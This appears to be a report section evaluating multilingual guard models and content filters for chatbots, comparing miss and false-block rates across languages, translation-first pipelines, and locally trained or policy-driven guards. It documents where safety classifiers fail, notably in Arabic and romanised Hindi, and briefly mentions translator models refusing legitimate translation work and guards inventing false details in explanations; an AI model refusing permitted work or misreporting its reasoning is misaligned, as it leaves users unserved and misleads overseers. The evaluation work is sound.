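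Qwen3Guard offers a coarser choice, with only a strict and a loose mode. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", it has a third label, "controversial", for content that some policies would allow and others wouldn't. Strict mode treats controversial content as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. To find controversial examples, Alibaba trained a strict model and a lenient one on half of its data and had them label the other half. When the two disagreed, Alibaba labeled the example controversial.

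The same threshold can give very different results in different languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that an open toxicity classifier typically scored harmless messages at 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore flag the typical harmless message in Portuguese but not in French. A company could set a separate threshold for each language, but it would first need labelled messages in each one.

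A guard model can run before, during or after the main model's answer. Before the answer, it has to predict from the request alone whether the main model will respond safely. Afterwards it can check the answer itself, but this delays the reply. A second version of Qwen3Guard labels each token as the main model generates it, so a company can stop an answer partway through, with a modest loss of accuracy.

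PGuard also runs while the main model is answering, but it reads that model's activations instead of using a separate language model. This adds only 0.82–2.26% to the running time of a 122-billion-parameter model. PGuard only works if the company runs the main model itself, so a bank that rents a closed model can't use it. Because it depends on the main model's activations, PGuard would presumably also inherit any weakness that model has in Hindi.

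More careful checking takes longer. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, with three speeds. The fast mode gives a label straight away, in 0.43 seconds on average. The slow mode first checks the content against each rule in turn and takes 7.28 seconds. The hybrid mode starts with a quick label and calculates its confidence in it:

confidence = P(chosen label) ÷ [P(safe) + P(unsafe)]

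If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.48 and "safe" 0.32, its confidence in "unsafe" is 0.48 ÷ 0.80, or 0.6. The hybrid mode runs the slow check only if this confidence is below a preset level, and it averages 0.67 seconds. On ordinary text the slow mode was hardly more accurate than the fast one, so a bank would gain little by making every customer wait seven seconds for it.

### Precision, recall and F1

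Suppose a guard checks 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 120 messages, and 80 of those are harmful, so it misses 20 harmful messages and flags 40 harmless ones.

- *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that are harmful: 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67.
- *Recall* is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags: 80 ÷ 100, or 0.80. The miss rate is the remainder, 20%.
- *F1* combines the two: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.73 here. It is high only if both are high.

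Most papers on guard models report F1, which gives misses and false blocks equal weight, although a bank may care much more about one than the other. F1 also depends on how common harm is in the test. Suppose a guard misses 20% of harmful messages and flags about 4.4% of harmless ones. If it checked 100,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, it would miss 20 and flag about 4,440 harmless messages, giving a precision of 0.02 and an F1 of 0.03. With the same error rates, its F1 would be much higher on a test where more of the messages were harmful. Such a test is therefore a poor guide to how the guard will do in customer support, where harmful messages are rare.

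### One classifier for all languages, or translation first

A company can run one multilingual classifier on messages in their original language, or translate everything into English and use an English classifier. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes weaknesses in both approaches. Direct classification works unevenly across scripts, dialects and low-resource languages, and any bias in the training labels spreads to every language. Translation can change the meaning of a message, or add or remove an insult. In MultiJail, a request about car theft was mistranslated into Bengali as one about warming up a car. A similar error could keep a filter from catching a harmful request.

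*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a paper from Meta, compares translating text before classifying it with classifying it directly, using text in 17 languages that people had written and labelled. It measures how often each method ranks a toxic message above a harmless one. The best translation method beat the best direct classifier in 13 of 16 languages when no classifier had been trained on similar text in the language, but in only 3 of 7 when one had.

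The first result somewhat overstates the advantage of translation, because the researchers picked the best of many combinations of translator and classifier after seeing the scores. When they used the same classifier for both methods, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages. But its advantage grew with the amount of text available in a language and the quality of the translation, so it helps least in the low-resource languages that most need help.

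A safety-tuned language model used for translation may also refuse to translate a toxic message. Extra training on translation reduced these refusals, but it could make detection less accurate in low-resource languages. A company would do better to use a dedicated translation system, or at least to send staff any message the translator refuses instead of letting it through.

These were mostly small classifiers that detect abuse on social media, and a modern guard model may handle Hindi much better. The results support translation as a stopgap for languages that a company's guard doesn't cover. A bank whose guard was trained on Hindi chats has less reason to translate its Hindi conversations.

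### What the open models learned from

Translation also supplies most of the training data for multilingual guards. For *PolyGuard* (2025), Kumar, Jain and colleagues collected 1.91 million training examples in 17 languages. Of these, 1.47 million were machine translations of WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset, and the other 0.43 million came from real conversations with chatbots. Language models labelled the English examples, and each translation kept the label of its original.

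For each language, the researchers asked proficient speakers to check 50 examples, and they rated the translations 81 out of 100 on average. The speakers' majority verdicts on the English and translated versions agreed almost perfectly (0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance), so translation rarely changed whether a text was harmful. But individual speakers agreed with each other much less (0.46). People often disagree about what is harmful, which limits how well any guard can score.

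Even accurate translations make poor training data if the source texts are poorly chosen. The most common harms in the translated data were non-violent crime and hate, while in the real conversations they were sex crimes and sexual content. A guard trained only on translations might therefore learn from too few examples of the harmful content people actually send.

Kumar and colleagues trained one version of PolyGuard only on translations and another only on real conversations. On PolyGuardPrompts, their own test set, the version trained on translations had an F1 of 0.85 and the other 0.65, but this test set is a translation of WildGuardMix's English test examples. On a collection of other multilingual tests, both versions scored 0.75, although the one trained on real conversations had less than a third as many training examples. Translated data seems to help most when the test comes from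 the same source.

Qwen3Guard has a much longer list, with 119 languages and dialects. Of its 1.19 million training examples, 27% are in Chinese and 22% in English. Eleven more languages, including Korean, Indonesian and Arabic, account for another 47%, and the rest together make up less than 6%. Alibaba used its own translation model to extend the data to 15 additional languages. For most of the 119, Qwen3Guard must therefore depend on what its underlying model, Qwen3, learned about the language in general. That may be enough to recognise a blunt threat, but probably not a local insult.

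SingGuard's developers also translated Chinese and English text, then had a model judge every translation again under the same policy and discarded those whose intent no longer matched the category. This check should remove translations like the one about warming up a car, but it can't add harms that nobody had described in Chinese or English.

The main commercial services also differ in their documented language coverage. The table compares them with the open models, including Meta's Llama Guard. *PL-Guard* (2025) lists the languages Llama Guard covers.

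| Guard model or service | Languages | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai | supported |
| PolyGuard | the same eight, plus Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Swedish | trained and tested |
| Qwen3Guard | 119 languages and dialects | supported, with most training data in 13 |
| Microsoft content filters | Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish | trained and tested |
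| Amazon content filters, Standard tier | a longer list that includes Hindi but not Yoruba | some tuned and tested, others only tested |
| OpenAI moderation model | 40 languages in a comparison with its predecessor | tested |

Many main models refuse harmful requests less reliably in Swahili, Javanese and Yoruba than in English, but these languages are missing from the lists of supported languages for Llama Guard, PolyGuard and Microsoft. A company that needs a guard in one of them may have to choose a model with broad but thin coverage, such as Qwen3Guard, or translate the text before checking it.

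### Scores on translated and collected text

*SingGuard* compares guard models on two multilingual sets of user prompts: PolyGuardPrompts, which consists of translations, and RTP-LX, which the paper describes as real toxic prompts collected in several languages. Qwen3Guard-8B in loose mode had the largest drop, from an F1 of 0.84 on PolyGuardPrompts to 0.52 on RTP-LX. In strict mode, the same model dropped only from 0.88 to 0.86.

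We can also use the published accuracy, precision and recall to calculate how many harmless prompts each model flagged on RTP-LX. These figures imply that about three quarters of the prompts are harmful. The last row of the table shows the scores a filter would get by labelling every prompt unsafe.

| Model | F1, PolyGuardPrompts | F1, RTP-LX | Harmful prompts missed, RTP-LX | Harmless prompts flagged, RTP-LX (calculated) |
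|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-8B | 0.88 | 0.89 | 14% | 19% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 0.88 | 0.86 | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 0.84 | 0.52 | 65% | 3% |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 0.80 | 0.88 | 7% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1, used as a guard | 0.79 | 0.61 | 55% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 71% | 4% |
| Every prompt labelled unsafe | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0% | 100% |

Qwen3Guard's strict mode has no higher an F1 score on RTP-LX than a filter that blocks everything. It is a better filter because it passes most harmless prompts, but this barely raises F1 when harmless prompts are scarce. Granite Guardian has a higher F1 score even though it flags 60% of the harmless prompts. A bank that chose its guard model by F1 on RTP-LX could easily end up blocking harmless prompts from its customers.

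Language explains part of the fall in loose mode. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Qwen3Guard-8B in loose mode scored 0.75 on RTP-LX in English and averaged 0.44 across 30 languages grouped as "others". In strict mode, the figures were 0.92 and 0.84. The model seems to label many more harmful prompts "controversial" outside English, so a company that chooses loose mode to avoid false blocks loses much more protection in those languages than in English.

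Guards trained mainly on English do far worse in other languages. WildGuard, an open model trained on the original English WildGuardMix, scored 0.94 on English RTP-LX prompts, slightly better than Qwen3Guard, but only 0.17 on Arabic ones. Testing the two only in English would therefore favor WildGuard, the wrong choice for an international product.

Commercial moderation services also perform worse outside English. On MultiJail, Kumar and colleagues found that the F1 score of OpenAI's moderation model fell from 0.83 in English to 0.67 in other languages, while the score of Google's service fell only from 0.83 to 0.81. On XSafety, another multilingual test set, OpenAI's score fell from 0.58 to 0.22 and Google's from 0.50 to 0.42. Messages that mixed languages lowered OpenAI's score from 0.83 to 0.74 but hardly changed Google's.

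PolyGuard did better than both services on the mixed messages and on MultiJail, but Google's service beat it on XSafety outside English. PolyGuard's developers ran these comparisons using automatic labels, so small differences between the systems shouldn't count for much. The tests are from April 2025, but they may well describe what OpenAI's customers use today, because the company's only dated moderation model is from September 2024.

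Tests on translated text can make a guard look about equally accurate in every language. On the answers in PolyGuardPrompts, Qwen3Guard-8B scored 0.78 in English, 0.77 in Arabic and an average of 0.77 across eight languages, including Hindi. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports miss rates by language on the same answers for a different guard, which has 0.8 billion parameters and an average F1 of 0.83 over 17 languages. The published totals imply that this guard misses about 7% of harmful answers overall, but it misses 4.6% in English and 22.2% in Hindi. Its developers used its mistakes on this test to create extra training data, so it would probably do worse on new text.

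### Five systems and eleven languages

The most detailed evidence on language gaps comes from an October 2026 audit, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston tested whether moderation systems detect hatred or only react to words that often appear with it. Native-speaking experts wrote or checked the test messages in all 11 languages, so the audit avoids many of the faults of machine translation.

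Some of the messages were *implicit hate*, statements that demean a group without slurs, swearing or open insults. The others were harmless but could be mistaken for hate, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it, a neutral mention of a minority, or friendly swearing. A system that judges by vocabulary will tend to miss the implicit hate and flag the harmless messages.

The researchers tested five open systems: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, the smallest and largest versions of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard. For Qwen3Guard, they counted only the "unsafe" label as a flag, as in loose mode. The table shows the results for the two larger guard models.

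| Language | Qwen3Guard-8B: hate missed | Qwen3Guard-8B: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| Spanish | 9.3% | 30.5% | 4.3% | 63.5% |
| Dutch | 10.0% | 25.1% | 2.1% | 58.9% |
| Italian | 11.4% | 26.1% | 1.4% | 59.1% |
| French | 12.1% | 30.3% | 5.0% | 63.0% |
| Portuguese | 12.3% | 25.6% | 3.6% | 63.6% |
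| German | 15.9% | 31.0% | 5.5% | 65.4% |
| Polish | 18.6% | 31.1% | 2.9% | 63.9% |
| Mandarin | 24.3% | 23.0% | 5.7% | 61.2% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 15.9% | 69.0% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 77.1% | 19.9% | 40.0% | 56.7% |

Qwen3Guard-8B caught more than nine in ten hateful statements in English but fewer than one in four in romanised Hindi. In every language, PolyGuard missed far fewer hateful statements but flagged more than half of the harmless statements that resembled them. PolyGuard's rate of false flags was highest in Arabic, and its rate of misses there was second highest.

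The simpler systems failed in other ways. The word list flagged 52.7% of harmless look-alikes in English. In romanised Hindi it flagged nothing, hateful or harmless, because its Hindi words were in Devanagari. The toxicity classifier flagged between 39% and 62% of the look-alikes, depending on the language, and missed between 19% and 54% of the hate. The smallest Qwen3Guard missed 15.0% of the hate in English and 72.1% in romanised Hindi. Strict mode would hardly solve this, because in that mode it flagged 78–85% of the look-alikes in ten of the languages and 68% in Hindi.

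The word list and all three guard models flagged fewer harmless messages in Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed a lot of hateful ones. An audit that counted only false flags would have wrongly concluded that they treated Hindi fairly. A bank that judged its filter by customer complaints could make the same mistake, because customers notice a blocked message but seldom report an attack that the filter let through to someone else.

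Changing the threshold can't fix most of this. Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well each system ranked implicit hate above the look-alikes, which doesn't depend on the threshold. In Arabic, Qwen3Guard-8B and PolyGuard both scored 0.59, and in romanised Hindi both scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. The individual native speakers who labelled the same messages scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi on a comparable measure, so the messages were not too obscure to judge.

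Arabic and romanised Hindi fell further behind the other nine languages as the guard models got larger. Averaged over those nine, the ranking score rose from 0.65 for the smallest Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both larger guards, but it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in romanised Hindi. PolyGuard's training data included Arabic and Hindi, though the Hindi data may not have helped much with romanised text if most of it was in Devanagari.

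In 51 of the 55 combinations of five systems and 11 languages, the system did reliably worse than individual native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the speakers themselves had called 55% of the supposedly harmless messages hateful. The French test was apparently too contested to show much about the models.

An important limitation of the audit is that it used the guard models to moderate hate speech, although they are designed to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. PolyGuard received each statement as a user's message to a chatbot, with an empty answer. A guard designed to judge requests may reasonably flag a message that quotes hatred, so 57–69% is not an estimate of the share of ordinary customers' messages that PolyGuard would block. The differences between languages are harder to explain by this mismatch, because it was the same in English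 and Arabic.

The test messages also follow templates, and people may write more varied hate. The messages had been public for years, so the models may have trained on some of them, which would make the results too favourable. Sabadin and Harding work for Tuteliq, a company that develops systems to detect harmful behaviour online, and Kingston advises it. All three therefore have an interest in showing that existing filters rely too much on words. However, they tested none of the company's products, and they released their code and each system's results so others can check the figures.

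### Whether guard models share the language gap

The tested guard models also work less well in other languages than in English, mainly because they miss more harm, and the size of the gap depends on the language. Qwen3Guard-8B's miss rate for hate was at most 16 percentage points higher in Mandarin, Polish and six other widely spoken languages than in English, and PolyGuard's was at most five points higher. A company that serves Spain, Italy and Brazil has more reason to worry about false blocks than about a language gap. One that serves Egypt, or Indian customers who type Hindi in Latin letters, could get far less protection from the same guard.

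Guards do worse in some languages partly for the same reason the main models do. Developers build them on general language models and train them largely on English safety data or translations of it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out that a guard that scores well in English can do much worse in other languages simply because its training never tested the line between safe and unsafe in them. A guard built on the same base model as the chatbot may also miss the same harmful content. The bank should therefore look for a guard that catches what its main model misses in Hindi, which general rankings of guards don't measure.

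There is less evidence for low-resource languages, but it supports the same conclusion. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test for African languages, found that every family of guard models scored highest in English, where one Qwen model reached an F1 of 0.99. It calls such scores a "deceptive ceiling" because they don't carry over to low-resource languages.

Better tests are slowly appearing. For *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote test messages in each language based on local AI regulations, with no translation at any stage. Their 13 language settings include Turkish and Canadian French, but not Hindi, Bengali or Swahili.

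## Guard models and written policies for one country or use

If a general guard model misses too much harm in one market, a company can train a guard on text from that market or give the general guard a custom policy. Training mainly helps when the guard handles the local way of writing poorly, while a policy mainly helps when it processes the text well but lacks the local rule. The Indian bank could need both training on Hindi in Latin letters and a policy for its rule on unregistered savings schemes.

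### A guard for Mandarin as people write it in Taiwan

Several guard models cover Mandarin, but *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) found that they often misjudge messages from Taiwan. Some words have different meanings there. *Xífù*, for example, usually means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking places. Many people in Taiwan also mix Mandarin with Taiwanese Hokkien, another Chinese language, and write Hokkien words in characters chosen for their sound. A guard that reads those characters as Mandarin can miss a crude sexual message. Norms also differ between Mandarin-speaking places, so the same message may need different labels. For example, Taiwan allows same-sex marriage and Singapore doesn't, which may change how a guard should label a message about it.

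Chu and colleagues at the telecoms company Chunghwa Telecom started with about 25,000 conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and about 75,000 posts from a popular gossip board, both from public collections. They kept only the users' questions. They used two general filters, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation model, to help select 2,939 messages, and at least two people labelled each one. The annotators marked a message as unsafe only if a guard should block it, and left sensitive but legitimate topics for the main model to handle. They found 669 unsafe messages, 621 from the gossip board and 48 from the chatbot.

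To get more unsafe examples, the researchers had an uncensored language model write three harmful variations of each of 882 chatbot messages that the annotators had judged safe. People checked the variations and kept 633. The researchers then added 16,832 harmless messages from those that the general filters had scored as low in toxicity. They used a single graphics processor (GPU) to train Llama Guard 3, which has eight billion parameters, on 16,267 of the messages. They tested the trained model on 665 others, of which 133 were harmful.

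| Guard model | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, before local training | 43.6% | 2.6% | 0.68 |
| TWGuard | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.97 |
| TWGuard, trained on only 1,078 messages | 2.3% | 1.7% | 0.96 |

Local training reduced both misses and false blocks here, although it usually improves only one. The result with the smaller training set is almost as encouraging, because many companies could collect 1,000 labelled messages but few have 16,000. About half of those 1,078 messages were harmful, which probably made the guard more likely to block. For a bank with two million harmless messages a month, a false-block rate of 1.7% instead of 0.2% would mean 30,000 more false blocks a month.

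Qwen3Guard in strict mode blocked 3.9% of the harmless messages, and 18 of its 21 false blocks concerned politics. In one, a user asked a chatbot to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine, which is ordinary political discussion in Taiwan.

TWGuard's results are probably inflated. The test messages came from the same collections as the training messages, and 69% of Llama Guard's misses were rhetorical questions in a style typical of Taiwanese gossip forums. TWGuard may have learned partly to associate that style with harm, which would help much less with messages from a bank's customers. Its false block rate is based on one mistake in 532 harmless messages, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

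The choice of harmless messages is a more serious problem. If general filters miss Taiwanese slang, some of the messages they scored as low in toxicity may be harmful. TWGuard would then have learned to let those messages through, and they would also count as harmless in the test. Since most obviously toxic messages were excluded, the harmless ones were presumably easy to recognise. I therefore expect more misses and more false blocks in a real product, but the drop in misses from 58 to 8 is too large for these faults to explain easily.

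### Guards for Singapore, Southeast Asia, India and Africa

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, built its own guard because general filters misread Singlish, the local mixture of English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. In examples from *LionGuard* (2024), the first version caught insults based on local abbreviations that OpenAI's filter and Llama Guard missed. But it missed a plain English comment calling Malaysian residents "leeches", which both general filters caught. A local guard may therefore work best alongside a general one.

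The next version, *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), trains only a small classifier. An OpenAI service first turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and the classifier uses those numbers as input. Retraining the classifier takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor. Adapting Llama Guard 3 to the same task took 16 hours on a data-centre GPU and gave similar accuracy.

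The source of the training text affected the guard's performance far more than the size of the model did. Training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.45 for public English datasets alone and 0.82 for both together. Adding machine translations into Malay and Tamil made the guard worse, apparently because the translations often lost the insult.

On RabakBench, a Singaporean test, LionGuard 2 reached an F1 of 0.88 in Singlish, while the best of four commercial services reached 0.70. In Tamil it reached only 0.67, behind Google's service at 0.73. The comparison somewhat favours LionGuard 2, because Tan and colleagues scored every system on the risk categories they had trained their own guard to recognise. GovTech now offers LionGuard 2 to government services, though the guard will need retraining if OpenAI changes the embedding model it uses.

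A guard model built for Singapore may not work for its neighbours. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that 20 guard models did worse in Southeast Asian languages than in English. Local names and places caused little trouble when a message's intent was clear, but the guards often missed regional taboos. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) tried to address this with about 870,000 synthetic examples in each of eight languages. Language models wrote messages on local food, festivals, politics and other subjects from the viewpoint of invented residents.

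Another model labelled each message ten times on a five-step scale from safe (0) to harmful (1), and the average determined the final label. For example, six "sensitive" labels (0.5) and four "harmful" labels (1) would average 0.7, above the 0.66 needed to count as harmful. Thirty-two native speakers then checked 100 examples each and found that 8.2% had poor writing and wrong labels.

The scores on culturally sensitive requests in regional languages were modest. They combine precision and recall across all thresholds, out of a maximum of 100. The largest SEA-Guard, with 12 billion parameters, scored 61.7, Qwen3Guard-8B scored 47.6 and LionGuard 2 scored 41.9. But ShieldGemma, a general guard from Google with 27 billion parameters, scored 59.4 without this regional training. Tasawong also led the work on the test, so an independent test would be useful.

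For India, *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) used Google Translate to extend an existing safety dataset to ten languages, and trained a four-billion-parameter model on two small GPUs. The model's average F1 was 0.88 for users' messages, and it beat CultureGuard, an earlier multilingual guard, by about 0.056. Harms tied to local culture were the hardest to detect. The source examples for those harms were in Hindi, and the Tamil and Malayalam versions were translated from them. The test came from the same translated collection. Given GovTech's experience with translation, the bank should be cautious about these scores.

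Bramhecha and colleagues also report that IndicGuard blocked none of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of 450 prompts, and caught 58.57% of the harmful ones. These results can't be right as they stand, because XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts, and the published overall accuracy of 58.67% is only possible if the researchers counted one prompt as harmless and the other 449 as harmful. The claim of no false blocks therefore seems to rest on one prompt.

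African languages have far less text to start from. For *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used Grok 3 to write scenarios set in particular countries, partly because other models refused to write about sensitive subjects. Grok 3 also wrote two safe and two unsafe requests for each scenario. Three native speakers labelled each request, and reviewers corrected the machine translations into ten languages, including Hausa, Twi and Yoruba. Existing guards did worse on these requests than general language models, and nearly half of the guards had an F1 of 0.53 or less. The small guards that Azime and colleagues trained on their own data were competitive with models up to 30 times larger.

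| Guard model | Training examples | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| TWGuard | 16,267 | at least two people labelled each of 2,939 real messages, and people checked the generated ones |
| LionGuard 2 | 26,207 | six people labelled a sample, which the team used to choose three language models to label the rest |
| SEA-Guard | about 870,000 per language | 32 people checked 100 examples each |
| IndicGuard | about 25,000 per language | the team mostly reused existing labels |
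| AfriGuard | about 960 per language, plus synthetic additions | three native speakers labelled each request, and reviewers corrected translations |

Computing is a minor cost for most of these projects, and labelling costs less than the number of messages might suggest. Chu and colleagues' annotators had to judge 2,939 real messages and up to 2,646 generated ones. If two people each spent a minute on every message, the work would take about 190 hours and cost around $3,400 at the $18 an hour that Tasawong and colleagues paid. Finding suitable messages and people who can agree on what to block is probably harder than paying for the work.

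### How a guard applies a written policy

The guard needs no extra training to apply a custom policy. It reads the policy together with each message and decides whether the message breaks it. If India's regulator registers a new savings scheme, the bank can edit one line and the guard will apply the change to the next message. But the policy has to contain the facts the guard needs. For example, the guard can't enforce a rule against recommending unregistered schemes without a list of the registered ones.

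OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model with versions of 20 and 120 billion parameters, works this way and reasons about the policy before classifying a message. BabelGuard-7B, which Zhao and colleagues built alongside their BabelSafe test, can work with or without a policy. It labels the message as safe or unsafe in general, identifies any supplied rule the message breaks, and adds a short explanation in English.

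To make BabelSafe, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 extract rules, article by article, from 17 laws, drafts and guidelines. This gave 157 rules for Chinese but only ten for Turkish. Language models then wrote pairs of simple requests, one that broke a rule and a similar one that didn't. They also wrote harder requests that sounded like professional enquiries, and answers close to the line between safe and unsafe. Five models labelled each item, given the relevant rule, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. The finished collection has 31,000 training items and 20,000 test items.

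The table gives misses first and false blocks second. Only the first two guards received the relevant rule.

| Guard model | Simple requests | Harder requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard-7B | 1% / 6% | 3% / 19% | 51% / 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 6% / 27% | 28% / 0% | 56% / 0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 56% / 6% | 96% / 0% | 97% / 0% |
| OpenAI moderation model | 99% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 99% / 0% |

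The table mostly shows that a guard model doesn't enforce rules missing from its own policy. It doesn't show that OpenAI's moderation model misses nearly all harm. Many BabelSafe rules concern the duties of companies that develop or use AI, such as keeping human oversight or labelling generated content, and OpenAI didn't design its filter to detect a request to skip a conformity assessment. BabelSafe also contains little about banking law or insults to a king, and five of its European settings share the EU's AI Act.

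Even with the rule, both guards missed about half of the unsafe answers. Some of those cases are debatable, since individual native speakers agreed with the labels on answers only 72.6% of the time, compared with 88.1% for simple requests. Even so, supplying a policy may not be enough for a bank that needs a guard to check its chatbot's advice.

BabelGuard also had an advantage because its training included other examples based on the same rules. Testing a guard on new rules is a better test of custom policies. Zhao and colleagues left a tenth of the rules out of an early round of training and then tested the guard on them. Supplying the missing rule raised the average F1 from 0.61 to 0.75. On harder requests, misses fell from 44% to 28%, and false blocks fell slightly. A written rule therefore helps, but the finished guard missed only 3% of harder requests overall, so training examples seem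 to help much more.

Guard models also take time to read a policy and reason about it. On the same GPU, Llama Guard 3 took 0.1 seconds per message, Qwen3Guard-8B 0.3, BabelGuard-7B 1.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B 13.3. Software built for fast serving would probably reduce these times, but a customer waiting for a reply would notice the difference.

### Writing the policy in English or in Farsi

A policy can be in English or in the customers' language, and the choice shouldn't matter if both versions mean the same thing. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, published by the open-source AI company Mozilla.ai, describes an experiment that tested this with chatbots for refugees. Roya Pakzad designed the scenarios and policies, and Daniel Nissani developed the software.

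A general guard would probably allow a chatbot to tell someone to contact their home country's embassy, but for a political asylum seeker, that advice could lead to persecution, arrest or deportation. The experiment's policy required answers to account for risks such as detention and government hostility, acknowledge that rules vary and change, and recommend professional help on legal and medical matters.

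The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in English and translated them into Farsi, for a total of 60. In one scenario, a user asked whether relatives in Iran could send money in cryptocurrency despite sanctions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small answered every scenario, and three guards judged each answer twice, once with the policy in English and once with it in Farsi. FlowJudge scored answers from 1 to 5 and Glider from 0 to 4, with higher scores for safer answers. The third guard, GPT-5-nano, gave only a pass or a fail.

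The table shows how many of each model's 60 answers received a substantially different judgement when only the policy's language changed. For FlowJudge and Glider, that means a change of at least two points, and for GPT-5-nano a different verdict, averaged over three runs.

| Guard model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glider | 22 | 24 | 32 |
| GPT-5-nano | 6 | 8 | 13 |
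| FlowJudge | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Glider's judgement changed in 36% to 53% of cases, which would make it very hard to rely on. But the researchers ran Glider only once with each policy, so they don't know how often its scores would change if it read the same English policy twice. Some of the changes may be random rather than caused by Farsi.

FlowJudge's judgments changed in only 0% to 3.3% of cases, but this may just be because it scores leniently. Its average scores were between 4.2 and 5.0, which left little room for change. Its scores also differed from those of the human annotator, who rated Mistral Small's Farsi answers lower than its English ones (3.55 against 4.10). FlowJudge with the English policy rated the Farsi answers higher (4.65 against 4.20).

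The guards' explanations were sometimes false. Glider flagged an answer for misrepresenting names that didn't appear in it, and in another case it described a user as Syrian without evidence. FlowJudge wrongly flagged an answer as discouraging medical help. Such fabrications were more common when the policy or the conversation was in Farsi. The guards also rated factual accuracy without any means of checking it. When the three chatbots gave inconsistent deadlines for appealing against an asylum decision in Italy, FlowJudge still rated an answer as factual and fully compliant. If a company has no Farsi speakers, its staff can read a guard's explanation in English but can't tell when it is wrong, because they can't read the original.

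One author, who is fluent in Farsi and has experience of migration, gave all the human scores, and nobody checked whether a second expert would have agreed. The comparisons between guards and human judgement are therefore less certain than the changes between policy languages, which don't depend on the human scores.

*UbuntuGuard* tests the same question on a larger scale. GPT-5 wrote its policies from questions by 155 African experts, including doctors, teachers and lawyers. The test also includes conversations that either follow or break these policies. The table gives F1 scores.

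| Model | Conversation and policy in English | African language, English policy | Both in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, a general model | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

An English policy worked better than a translated one for most of the models that can read a policy, though not for DynaGuard. Poor translation may explain part of the difference, because in several languages the machine translations of the policies were much worse than those of the conversations. The researchers discarded the worst translations, but only four native speakers checked a sample. A company that translates its policy automatically could easily have the same problem, so it should normally keep the policy in English and add important local words and examples in their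 original script.

Pakzad and Nissani also recommend including examples of safe and unsafe answers, naming the specific dangers, and telling the guard to flag uncertainty. These suggestions are sensible, but the researchers had not yet tested them.

### Which one to choose

Local training suits a product with many messages, a stable idea of harm and customers whose slang or spelling general guards misread. It fits the bank's trouble with Hindi in Latin letters, since a policy can't teach a guard to read a language it barely understands. A custom policy suits rules that are short, specific and likely to change, such as the list of registered savings schemes. It also suits a specialised service like the refugee chatbot, where advice that would be fine for most people can be dangerous. If the bank needs both, it can run a fast, locally trained guard on every message and send only conversations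 about investments to a slower guard with a policy.

Nobody has yet shown which method works better for the same market. Chu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-safeguard on Taiwanese messages, and it blocked 7.0% of the harmless ones, more than any other guard in the study. But they gave it Llama Guard's general policy rather than one that explained Taiwanese slang and politics.

A small company with no data and no native-speaking staff can start with a guard that someone else has trained and released, such as TWGuard, LionGuard 2 or IndicGuard. It should match the guard to the country as well as the language, because LionGuard 2 did poorly outside Singapore. It can also write a short policy in English if someone who knows the country supplies the rules.

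A company that lacks local knowledge can pay people by the hour for it. Zhao and colleagues hired native speakers for $12 an hour and legal professionals for $30 through Prolific, an online recruitment service. A few days of their time would be enough to list the main local dangers, correct the examples in the policy and label several hundred messages. If that is too expensive, the company can limit what the chatbot does in that language. A bank's Hindi chatbot could answer questions about opening hours and card fees and pass everything else to a person.

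## How much a guard model adds to a model that already refuses

The argument's third premise is that added safeguards prevent more harm than they cause. A few experiments have compared a whole system with and without a guard model. In most of them, the guard prevented some harmful answers, but fewer than its own test scores suggest, and the system refused more harmless requests.

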